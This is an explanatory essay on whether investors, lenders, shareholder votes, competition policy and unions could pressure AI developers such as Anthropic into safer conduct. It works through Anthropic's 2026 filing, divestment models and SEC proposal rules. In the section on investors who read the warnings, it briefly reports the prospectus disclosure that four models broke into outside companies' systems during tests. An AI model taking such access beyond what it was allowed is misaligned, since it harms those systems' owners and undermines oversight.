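# Funders, market power and organised labour as means of making AI development safer

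## How outside pressure could reach an AI developer

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many people who study these models expect serious harm from them, ranging from cyberattacks to a loss of human control over AI. Most of their proposals are for governments to pass laws or for the companies to adopt better policies. A smaller group of proposals relies on the people who provide the money, hardware, labour and custom a developer needs, since they could in principle make their support conditional. Leverage here means the ability to change a developer's decisions by giving, withholding or attaching conditions to something it needs. The three main approaches are to press investors, reduce the market power of the largest firms, or strengthen trade unions.

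### What a developer needs, and who supplies it

Anthropic is the best example to work through because in October 2026 it filed a Form S-1, the document in which a company about to sell shares to the American public describes its finances and risks.

An AI developer's first need is money. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. It went public in November, and the IPO and a private share sale raised $119.5 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), which puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. About $26 billion of the proceeds came from the private sale, whose buyers included Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, according to 金融界's *Anthropic融资1,073亿美元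 打破SpaceX上市时创造的纪录* (2026).

Pressure could also come from lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investment funds and banks commit $34.5 billion to a company set up solely for that deal. The company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips, and the chip designer Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss. A further $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres at five sites, where Google guarantees part of the rent.

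The second need is computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Anthropic owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Payments under the SpaceX agreement could reach $3.1 billion a month, but Fried (2026) notes in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

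Pressure could also reach a developer through its skilled staff, and there are surprisingly few of them. Anthropic employs about 5,300 people. By Rijo's figures, its share-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, or more than $400,000 per employee.

About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Fried adds that five customers accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue over the first nine months of the year, and that nearly half of first-half revenue came through online marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

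The last input is legal permission to build, connect to the grid, train on other people's work, and sell. In the United States, the most active contest is over land. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 states are organising against data centres. By its count, local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

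Amazon and Google sell Anthropic its computing power, own part of the company and resell its models. Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's holding at $74.2 billion on paper, and Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. So the firms best placed to put pressure on Anthropic are also among those that profit most when it grows.

### What pressure might change

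"Safer" can mean at least four different things here, and a campaign can win one without touching the others.

Pace is how soon a developer reaches a given capability. Safeguards are testing a model before release, monitoring its use and protecting it against theft. Disclosure is what the developer reveals to outsiders, for instance by publishing risk assessments and incident reports or by giving independent evaluators access. Permitted uses are what the developer allows customers to do with the model, such as surveillance or weapons work.

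Disclosure takes an AI developer some staff time and risks some embarrassment, but slowing down is a much bigger sacrifice because it puts revenue at stake. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees this difference in the company's own plans. On his reading, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company even if other developers don't, but it will do the rest of what it calls pacing the frontier, which means deliberately slowing the most advanced work, only if the whole industry does the same. So if investors or unions can obtain a report from a company, that is only weak evidence that they can slow it down.

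### Three movements with different aims

The proposals developed separately. Writers on AI safety forums, where the central worry is catastrophe, have drawn up long lists of ways to put pressure on the companies, including conditional investment, supplier terms, customer demands, insurance, the supply of recruits, regulation and lawsuits. The anti-monopoly movement objects to dominant firms' power over prices, rivals and politics, and would use competition law to limit it. The labour movement took up AI out of concern for its members' jobs. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI (AI Protest Actions #1)* recounts that the American writers' and actors' unions struck in 2023 with AI in film and television as a major theme, and that the actors' union later called a second strike over video games.

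Some safety advocates want to join these forces because many communities already want to stop the big technology companies for reasons of their own. *We are fighting a shared battle* traces those reasons to a common root, the companies' power to make decisions for large parts of humanity without oversight. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?* proposes that different communities act in parallel to restrict the data, work, uses and hardware available for larger models. Its suggestions include supporting union contracts that prevent employers from forcing workers to use AI, and auditors with the power to block unsafe products. The communities don't have to agree about extinction for this to work, since a farmer who objects to a data centre's water use can delay the same building that a safety advocate wants to stop.

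Allies with other aims stop campaigning once they achieve them. Residents may be content once the data centre moves to the next county or runs on clean power, but neither concession makes the model inside it less dangerous. A performers' union that wins consent and payment for its members' voices has no obvious reason left to oppose a more capable system. Anti-monopoly campaigners may want more competitors, which some safety researchers fear would speed up the race between AI developers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a London march where the leaders of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, spoke about existential risk. Another speaker, the academic Rachael Kent, had won a class action against Apple over its App Store pricing, and her speech hardly mentioned AI.

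Forum writers also disagree about tactics. Some think nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic people inside the companies, whose help any reform needs. Others reply that years of cordial relations have mostly helped the companies grow. The case for alliances looks strongest where an ally's demand restricts something every developer needs, because the ally's motive then matters less. Building sites fit that description fairly well, unlike contract terms at one film studio.

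### The four premises

Underneath, the three proposals share one argument. People outside the developer's management hold something it needs. They ask for safer conduct in return, and the developer agrees because losing the input would cost more. For AI development to become safer as a result, four premises have to be true:

1. The developer cannot replace the input in time.
2. Its holders can act together.
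3. They want safety.
4. Rivals do not cancel the gain.

A threat to withhold something from an AI developer is empty if someone else will provide it. It is doubtful whether funders can pass this test, because developers may find money elsewhere. In the chip financing that Epoch AI examined, lenders put up $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection at 8.5% interest, while the largest protected portion paid 5.75%. Losing a cautious backer would have made borrowing more expensive, though the gap overstates the effect because the protected lenders are also repaid first. The unprotected part was only 13% of the total, so the deal doesn't prove that Anthropic could have raised the whole sum without Broadcom. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the near-term limit on computing growth, and the $119.5 billion that arrived three months later supports that conclusion.

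That premise depends heavily on the words "in time". A site with permits and a large grid connection is much harder to find than a buyer for a listed share, which takes seconds. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that is powered, permitted and running. Anthropic has spread its purchases over several suppliers, which partly protects it, but when a project is delayed it must still ration use, turn new customers away for a while, or buy scarcer computing power elsewhere.

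The second premise concerns a collective action problem. Whoever refuses alone bears the whole loss, while any benefit goes to everybody, so each holder would prefer that somebody else did it. Small groups can coordinate more easily. Four companies hold most of Anthropic's cloud contracts and could easily agree on conditions in practice, although competition law may forbid it. Shareholders in a public company are scattered, which makes agreement harder. Employees fall in between, and trade unions exist largely to solve this problem for them.

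Those with great leverage over a developer may use it for something other than safety, and the terms that have come to light so far are commercial. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Amazon has accepted a 12% cap on its stake. A revenue target, if anything, encourages a developer to move faster. Staff paid largely in shares have a reason to care about the share price as well as about risk. Taken strictly, the third premise is stronger than the argument needs, because residents who block a data centre over water bills slow AI development without wanting to. But people who make AI safer only as a side effect will stop once their own concern is met, for example when the water company finds a new reservoir.

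### How rivals offset a gain

The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. Even if pressure on one developer works perfectly, some of the benefit can be lost because rivals carry on or pick up the money, staff or customers that the developer loses. The offset is the part of the benefit lost in this way.

Suppose there are two companies, and the leader would reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and its rival in month 15. If a campaign delays the leader by six months, to month 18, the rival still reaches the capability in month 15. The campaign therefore delays the capability's first appearance by three months rather than six.

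| Where the pressure falls | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Capability first exists | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 12 | None |
| Leader, six months | Month 18 | Month 15 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Both, six months each | Month 18 | Month 21 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Leader, six months; its staff and investors speed the rival up by two | Month 18 | Month 13 | Month 13 | 1 month |
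| Rival only, six months | Month 12 | Month 21 | Month 12 | None |

In general, if the leader is *g* months ahead and pressure delays it alone by *d* months, the capability arrives min(*d*, *g*) months later, so any delay longer than the lead has no further effect. If both companies slow by the same amount, the rival no longer offsets any of the delay, but a third developer close behind still could. One due in month 17 would cut the six-month gain to five.

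The fourth case matters for anyone planning a boycott. If the people and money that leave one company go to its competitor, the delay shrinks, and a large enough transfer makes the capability arrive sooner. A rival that gained four months would arrive in month 11, a month earlier than if nobody had protested. Delaying the leader also changes who gets there first, which is a loss if the leader was the more careful of the two. In the last case, the capability arrives on schedule, but the leader's margin grows from three months to nine. Whether a leader would use that margin to take more precautions is a question for models of racing, in which developers cut precautions to stay ahead.

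Competition affects the other outcomes differently. A safeguard at one company protects against accidents with that company's models whatever its rivals do, and the benefit is reduced only by the customers who leave because of the safeguard. Restricting permitted uses can lose nearly all of its benefit, because the customers who leave are the ones who wanted the forbidden use. Disclosure loses the least, because a published finding about one model can inform regulators and researchers everywhere.

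In late 2026, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. By 1 December, it was struggling to make progress on a $20 billion round, under added pressure from Anthropic's record listing, according to a German news report, *Zähe Finanzierungsrunde* (2026). Whatever the reasons, investors' hesitation about OpenAI coincided with heavy investment in Anthropic. Pressure on a funding source that several developers share would work more like the third row of the table. One candidate is the financing scheme behind Anthropic's chips. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone intend it to support several frontier developers, including OpenAI, through 2028, so a safety condition in the scheme would bind them all.

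### Exit and voice

Anyone with a complaint against an organisation can leave, or stay and argue. The economist Albert O. Hirschman called these exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Applied to an AI developer, exit means selling its shares, refusing to fund it, cancelling a contract or resigning. Voice means voting, negotiating or protesting while remaining a shareholder, funder, customer or employee.

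Exit is simple, and one person can do it alone, but it conveys little information. A manager who sees ten resignations knows that something is wrong but may not know what. Through voice, employees can explain the reason, but speaking up takes time and sometimes ends a career, because managers may treat it as disloyalty.

Hirschman gives the example of a state school in decline. The parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools first. The school loses the people who could have said what was wrong, has no financial reason to improve, and stays bad. The same could happen to an AI company if its most worried researchers resign and less worried ones replace them, or if cautious shareholders sell to buyers who give no thought to safety.

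Leaving and speaking up can also reinforce each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave, and in East Germany in 1989, the mass departure of some citizens drove others who wanted to stay to protest. A strike combines both, because workers temporarily withhold their labour to be heard but intend to return.

The people who supply an AI developer's different inputs vary widely in how easily they can leave (exit) or press for change from within (voice). Anthropic's business customers can leave almost at will. Its new public shareholders can leave just as easily but have less of a voice, since the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Divestment is a form of exit, while shareholder campaigns and collective bargaining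 are mainly voice. Competition policy affects how many alternatives there are. More developers would make a dissatisfied engineer's or customer's threat to leave more credible. Hirschman also saw a drawback to having more alternatives. In some cases, such as schools, he thought a tight monopoly might be preferable, because the people who care most would have to stay and complain.

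## Divestment and refusal to invest

The case for withholding money from AI developers rests on their need for investors, since they must pay for chips and buildings years before these earn anything. The return they must offer investors is their cost of capital. If enough investors refuse, a developer has to offer the rest a higher return, and some projects stop being worth building. Developers then build fewer data centres and reach dangerous capabilities later.

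Each of those steps is sound in principle. The dispute is about how many investors would have to refuse before a developer noticed.

### Selling old shares and refusing new money

Divestment normally means selling shares to another investor on a stock exchange. The company has no part in the sale and loses no money by it. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 combined new shares sold by the company with existing shares sold by earlier holders. Anthropic (2026) put the total sale at 1.127 billion shares for $83 each, or $93.5 billion. The company received $91.6 billion of this before fees, and the earlier holders received about $2 billion for their 23.6 million shares. An investor who refused to buy from those holders would have withheld no money from Anthropic.

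Selling existing shares can still hurt a company indirectly. If the share price falls, the company must issue more shares to raise the same sum or to pay its staff in stock. But a lower price also attracts buyers, which limits the fall. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) add that divestment probably weakens the pressure on management, because the votes pass to owners who care less about the company's conduct. The parents who left Hirschman's school weakened the pressure on its management in a similar way.

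Refusing to provide new money threatens a company more directly, because it can't build until somebody pays. But Berk and van Binsbergen expect this to have little effect when a project is profitable, since plenty of other investors will fund it instead. They see more promise in paying for worthwhile projects that would lose money and that nobody else would fund, or in buying shares and voting them. By this reasoning, financing unprofitable safety research changes more than turning down a profitable share offering.

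### How much refusal raises the cost of capital

Berk and van Binsbergen derive a formula for the effect of divestment. They start with a market in which all investors are alike and care only about risk and return. Then they let some of them refuse to hold certain companies, and calculate how much extra return those companies must offer before the remaining investors will hold all their shares. The result is approximately

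Δ*R* ≈ *M* × *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

*M* is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of a safe asset. *V* is the avoided companies' share of the market's total value, and *γ* is the fraction of investors' wealth held by those who refuse to invest in them. The term *γ*/(1 − *γ*) is the ratio of the refusers' wealth to that of the other investors, who must take up the unwanted shares. *ρ* is the correlation between the returns of the avoided companies and those of the rest of the market. If *ρ* is nearly 1, the two are close substitutes, and willing investors need hardly any extra return to swap one for the other.

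For American shares, Berk and van Binsbergen use a risk premium of 6%, a target group worth 27% of the market, refusal by 2% of investors and a correlation of 0.93. With these figures, refusal raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If 33% of investors refuse, the highest estimate from groups that promote ethical investing, the rise is 10.6 basis points. They conclude that refusers would need to hold more than 80% of the market to have a material effect.

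They also checked the prediction against share prices from 2002 to 2021, using a stock index that includes only companies that meet ethical standards. A company's price rose by about 0.24% when it joined the index, too little to distinguish from chance.

An example shows why these numbers matter so little to a builder. A hypothetical data centre costs $10 billion and earns $2.7 billion a year for five years. If the developer's cost of capital is 10%, those earnings are worth $10.235 billion today, so the project is worth $235 million more than it costs. The table shows the formula's results for the American figures, assuming that the whole increase falls on the developer.

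| Investors who refuse | Rise in cost of capital | Project's value above its cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $235 million |
| 2% | 0.4 basis points | $234 million |
| 33% | 11 basis points | $207 million |
| 50% | 22 basis points | $178 million |
| 80% | 88 basis points | $10 million |
| 90% | 197 basis points | −$260 million |

The developer cancels only when about 81% of investors refuse, even though the project's margin is thin. A data centre that earned $3 billion a year would survive a much larger boycott.

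The American figures cover a broad group of companies. Refusal would have more effect on AI developers, whose shares may have few close substitutes and may be more volatile than the market. The full formula includes a further factor, the variance of the avoided shares divided by the variance of the market, which Berk and van Binsbergen set to about one. Suppose instead that frontier developers make up 10% of the market, have a correlation of 0.5 with the rest and are twice as volatile. If a fifth of all investors refuse, the cost of capital rises by 45 basis points, enough to remove half of the example project's margin. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that 0.44 basis points is too low for AI. Organisers would still have to persuade a fifth of the world's investors to give up some of its most sought-after shares.

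### Evidence from South Africa and from polluting companies

The best-known divestment campaign targeted companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. About 150 educational institutions had sold shares in these companies by the end of the 1980s, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) examined whether market values changed when legislators or shareholders announced new pressure, and when companies announced that they were leaving the country. It found little discernible effect on banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. It also found weak evidence that institutions increased their holdings in companies that left.

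The economists suggest that the shares may have passed to "more indifferent investors and countries", or that South Africa may have been such a small part of these companies' business that they had little to lose there. The second explanation limits what we can learn about AI from the case. Many companies did leave South Africa although their share prices had barely moved, perhaps because leaving cost them little and staying was embarrassing. Anthropic or OpenAI can't give up frontier models as easily, because they have no other large business.

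Other researchers have found that refusal does affect financing. Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, cite nine studies suggesting that climate-minded investors have already changed companies' capital costs, though they call the conclusion contentious. One of the nine, by Daniel Green and Boris Vallee (2022), found that when banks stopped lending to coal companies, those that had relied on these banks borrowed less and their coal plants were more likely to close. An established bank may be harder for a company to replace than a shareholder, whose shares can be sold to someone else in seconds.

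Hartzmark and Shue studied what companies do when capital becomes more expensive. They used data on greenhouse gas emissions and company finances from 2002 to 2020, and compared the fifth of companies that emitted the most per dollar of revenue with the fifth that emitted the least. The dirtiest group emitted 261 times as much as the cleanest.

A company's capital costs often rise because its business is failing, which could itself change its emissions, so the two economists tried to isolate the effect of finance in three ways. They estimated each company's cost of capital from its share price and forecast earnings. They compared heavily indebted companies with others in the same industry after the same shock. And they tracked companies that pay high dividends as investors' demand for dividends rose and fell. All three tests found effects in the same direction. When the cost of capital rose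 by one percentage point, a dirty company emitted about 6.2 more tons per million dollars of revenue, while clean companies' emissions barely changed.

For the average dirty company, 6.2 tons is only about half a percent of its emissions, so an ordinary rise in capital costs has only a small effect. Financial distress had a larger effect, adding 40 to 75 tons. Hartzmark and Shue suggest that companies pollute more when capital is expensive because early cash becomes more attractive. An existing dirty plant brings in cash at once, while cleaner production costs money now and pays off later.

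An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose that, for the same outlay, it can either release a product early and earn $5 million every year, or make its models more reliable and earn $3 million next year, growing by 4% a year. At a 10% cost of capital, each option is worth $50 million. At 11%, the early release is worth $45.5 million and the reliability work $42.9 million, so the higher cost of capital favours releasing early.

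It would also discourage the training of much larger models, another expensive investment with late returns. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough rise in capital costs shrinks a polluter's total emissions, even as each unit of output becomes dirtier. The AI parallel is a developer that advances more slowly but takes less care with what it releases. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the main danger is capabilities that don't exist yet or careless use of existing ones.

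### Which developers need outside money

Google and Meta pay for most of their AI work with profits from advertising, although both also borrow. Investors who shun their shares can lower the share price, but neither company has to sell new shares to keep building AI. OpenAI is far more exposed because it relies on outside money to cover its losses. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

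Anthropic lies between these cases. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue reached $16.8 billion. Customers therefore already pay for its current operations, but it has committed to spend much more. Its amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, which include more than its cloud contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

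Anthropic raised $91.6 billion from the listing and another $26 billion from the private sale of non-voting shares to suppliers. Added to the $131.7 billion it held in June, this gave it about $249 billion, ignoring fees and whatever it earned and spent in the meantime. That is three and a half times its computing bill for the first year, but only 55% of its obligations to the end of 2030.

Before the listing, a broad refusal to invest might have forced Anthropic to scale back its plans. Now the company could go without new investors for a couple of years, and longer if revenue keeps growing, so a campaign that began in 2027 would have little leverage until Anthropic next needed to raise money.

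### Investors who had read the warnings

Some people expect investors to hold back once they understand the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic's share sale comes close to testing this, because the company described those dangers to prospective investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus devoted more than 90 pages to risk factors. In it, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that are becoming harder to monitor. It disclosed that four of its models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. It also conceded that capabilities might advance faster than it can develop safety measures.

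Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. The initial sale raised $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for members of the public (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). By the end of the first day the price had risen from $83 to $97.17 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026), so Anthropic could probably have charged more.

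The purchases don't show that buyers judged the risk to be negligible. Many probably read little of the prospectus, and companies list so many dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits that investors learn to skip them. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic played down the chance of human extinction and treated misbehaving models mostly as an ordinary business problem. No one knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings.

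An investor who understands and fears the risks of AI also has little financial reason to stay away. If one company's model destroyed civilisation, every other investment would become worthless too, so selling that company's shares offers no protection. Suppose an investor believes there is a 10% chance that AI ends in catastrophe and a 90% chance that Anthropic becomes enormously valuable. Only the second outcome affects which shares are worth owning. Share prices can reflect the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation, but they reflect the risk of the worst outcomes poorly. An investor who refuses to buy because of those outcomes is acting on conscience, and Anthropic's sale suggests that too few investors do this to affect the price.

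### Safety-minded money at the start

A small group of investors can matter more when a company is new and has no product to sell. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest donors to AI safety research, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and another donor to AI safety causes, led a $580 million round the following year.

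If these investors had refused in 2021, they would more likely have delayed Anthropic, or pushed it sooner towards commercial backers, than prevented it. Their money may have been hard to replace, because Anthropic had no product and ChatGPT had not yet made such companies fashionable. People worried about AI risk led its first two rounds, which suggests that ordinary investors were less eager. But others might have stepped in, because several of the founders had held senior posts at OpenAI, and Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also joined Anthropic's first round.

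The chance to influence Anthropic by refusing to invest didn't last long. Institutions put more than $90 billion into the company in roughly the first five months of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The $124 million from the first round is less than a thousandth of the total Anthropic had raised by June. If Tallinn and Moskovitz had refused to invest that year, the company would not have had to change its plans.

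It is harder to say whether an earlier refusal would have made AI safer. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had one fewer serious competitor and might have felt less pressure to move quickly. But the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic put more emphasis on safety than most of the industry, and with other investors they might have had less freedom to do so. Anthropic's funders were betting that having a careful developer among the leading companies would do more good than the added competition would do harm.

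Investors who refuse on principle to fund AI companies also have no gains from them to give away. Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. With staff pledges, company contributions and a new fund that will receive 5% of Anthropic's shares, Inquisitr reports a possible total of $156 billion for charity. Even a small part of that would hugely increase funding for safety research. But charities expecting grants from Anthropic shares have a reason to want the share price to rise, and they may be slow to support anything that would hold the company back.

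### Lenders, insurers and a funding downturn

Financial pressure is more likely to work through loans than through shares. A shareholder may accept a serious risk of failure because the company could become worth ten times as much. A lender receives the same interest however well the company does, so it pays closer attention to what could go wrong. Loans also involve fewer decision-makers. Apollo and Blackstone sought the lenders for Anthropic's chip financing, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. A few people at such firms draft the terms that every lender in the deal accepts, and they could require outside testing or incident reporting.

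Breaking such a term could be expensive. Mills reports that Anthropic warned that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements, force early repayment of debt and endanger its access to computing power. A lender with a modest share of the debt could therefore threaten Anthropic with consequences much larger than the loss of that lender's own loan.

Lenders, though, want to be repaid. Most of the lenders in the chip deal can fall back on both the chips and Broadcom's promise. An accident that harmed the public but left Anthropic able to pay would cost them nothing. They have a financial reason to demand safeguards against events that could bankrupt the company or shut down its models, but much less reason to ask it to slow down.

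Insurers' influence is similarly limited. Lenders generally require borrowers to insure their buildings and equipment, so a data centre without cover may not get a loan. But property insurance covers risks such as fire and flood, which have little to do with what a model does. Liability insurers have a better reason to ask for testing, since they pay when a customer or bystander sues. However, they are not exposed to losses above the policy limit, and the harms that worry safety advocates are far larger than any policy would cover. Anthropic can also cover many losses from its own cash. Liability cover is more likely to influence smaller developers and the businesses that use their models.

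Refusal works badly in a boom, when someone else is always ready to invest. A downturn would give all these funders more power because companies might not find another investor. The mismatch Kahn describes at Anthropic, between fixed computing bills and customers who can leave, could make a downturn severe. If sales fell and investors became nervous at the same time, even a modest group of funders could set conditions.

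The wind-power company Ørsted shows how quickly expensive capital can stop construction. In late 2023 it cancelled two large projects off New Jersey and wrote down $4 billion, and the head of its American business blamed the rise in interest rates. According to Hartzmark and Shue, he estimated that each extra percentage point on the company's cost of capital added $16 to $20 to the price of its power. Data centres, like wind farms, need most of their money before they earn anything. But interest rates rose for every borrower at once, and no divestment campaign has raised the cost of capital that widely.

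A developer also has the most reason to save money on testing or release a model early during a slump. If AI developers behave like the polluters in Hartzmark and Shue's data, pushing them close to bankruptcy would make them less careful. Funders who want safer conduct would do better to offer a struggling developer money with conditions than to refuse to fund it.

A slump in investment would hit OpenAI first because it depends heavily on outside money. Google and Meta could keep building with their advertising profits, and their progress would offset much of any delay at OpenAI.

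## Shareholder votes and who controls the companies

Investors who keep their shares can use them to press a developer for safer conduct. This avoids a weakness of boycotts, which fail when someone else buys the shares. But it requires enough votes, and at most frontier developers a few founders or a special body can outvote everyone else.

### Votes, board seats, vetoes and lawsuits

An ordinary share usually carries one vote at the annual meeting. Shareholders elect the directors, approve mergers and vote on proposals from other shareholders. The directors choose the chief executive and oversee what the company builds. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the law puts the board in charge of running the business, so shareholder proposals are usually only advisory, though votes to elect directors are binding.

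Large early investors often negotiate for a board seat, which gives them information and a vote on the board's decisions. But directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, so they can't simply carry out the wishes of the investor who nominated them. Early investors may also negotiate the right to veto particular actions, such as a sale of the company. An investor could in principle ask for a veto over the release of any model that fails a safety test.

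Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf, though courts rarely overrule a business decision that directors made honestly and with proper information. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware lets shareholders sue to enforce this balancing duty if together they own 2% of a listed company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, about 24,000 shares would be enough. Winning would be much harder, because directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that every sensible person would reject.

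### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Small investors can put a question to all of a company's shareholders at almost no cost. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, obliges companies to print qualifying proposals in the proxy statement they send out before the annual meeting. The process works like this:

1. An investor qualifies by holding $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one.
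2. The investor sends the company a proposal of up to 500 words, at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement, and offers times to discuss it.
3. The company prints the proposal, persuades the investor to withdraw it, or claims one of the rule's 13 grounds for leaving it out. One ground is that the proposal concerns ordinary business. Another is that the company has already done most of what it asks.
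4. A company that intends to leave a proposal out tells the SEC and the investor at least 80 days before it files the final proxy statement.
5. If the proposal goes in, the board adds its reply, and shareholders vote, mostly by returning a form before the meeting.
6. The investor can bring a defeated proposal back if it won at least 5% on its first vote, 15% on its second, or 25% on any later one. The count covers the past five years.

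At the fourth step, SEC staff used to review companies' decisions to exclude proposals. A company would ask them to confirm that they didn't object, and if they refused, the company usually printed the proposal. The staff withdrew from most of this work for the 2026 season and stopped answering requests altogether on 14 August, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026).

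Amazon's ballot suggests that review by SEC staff made a difference. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025. The staff agreed in five cases, investors withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. An investor who thinks an exclusion is unlawful can still sue, but a lawsuit costs far more than submitting a 500-word proposal.

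Founders' votes can also keep a proposal from returning to the ballot. At Alphabet, a proposal for a report on how the company oversees the data used to train AI won 12.3% in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026. Because the proposal fell short of 15% on its second vote, Alphabet may leave it off the ballot in 2027. An estimated 38% of votes outside the founders' special class of shares supported it, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a data vendor. The vendor expects the proposal to be eligible again, but misstates the 15% threshold.

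### The plan to rescind the rule

On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. State law and each company's own rules would then decide whether the company had to print shareholders' proposals. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that Congress never gave the SEC the power to make such a rule, and that a federal rule has kept states and companies from developing their own.

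Investors could still raise a proposal at the meeting itself, but most shareholders vote in advance. A second change would give companies more freedom to cast these shareholders' votes on proposals missing from the form, unless the shareholders opted out. McRitchie (2026) objects that silence would count as consent, in *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points against the plan.

The SEC expects companies to save $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie complains that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits, and points to "proxy access", the right of long-standing investors to list their own board candidates on the company's ballot. Proxy access spread from 6 companies to about 800. This is a useful precedent for safety advocates because the same demand reached hundreds of companies, including rivals. But proxy access costs a company little, so it would be a poor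 guide to how boards would respond to a request to delay a model.

Public comments closed on 20 November, and McRitchie says the SEC could take its final vote before the 2027 meetings. Investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" between states, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, already lets listed companies require investors to hold $1 million in shares or 3% of the votes before submitting a proposal.

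Some investors are trying to preserve the right to file shareholder proposals, one company at a time. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to preserve this right through 2027 in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group behind several AI proposals.

### When voting beats selling

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares voting with divestment in an economic model. Each company either pollutes, which does harm *h* to the world, or pays *d* to stop. Stopping is worthwhile if *h* is larger than *d*.

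An investor who owns a fraction *s* of the company loses *sd* if it pays to stop. The other shareholders lose (1 − *s*)*d*, and the world avoids *h*. The investor gives these effects on other people a weight *λ*, which is 0 for someone completely selfish and 1 for someone who values a stranger's dollar as much as their own. The investor votes to stop the pollution if

*λ*[*h* − (1 − *s*)*d*] > *sd*

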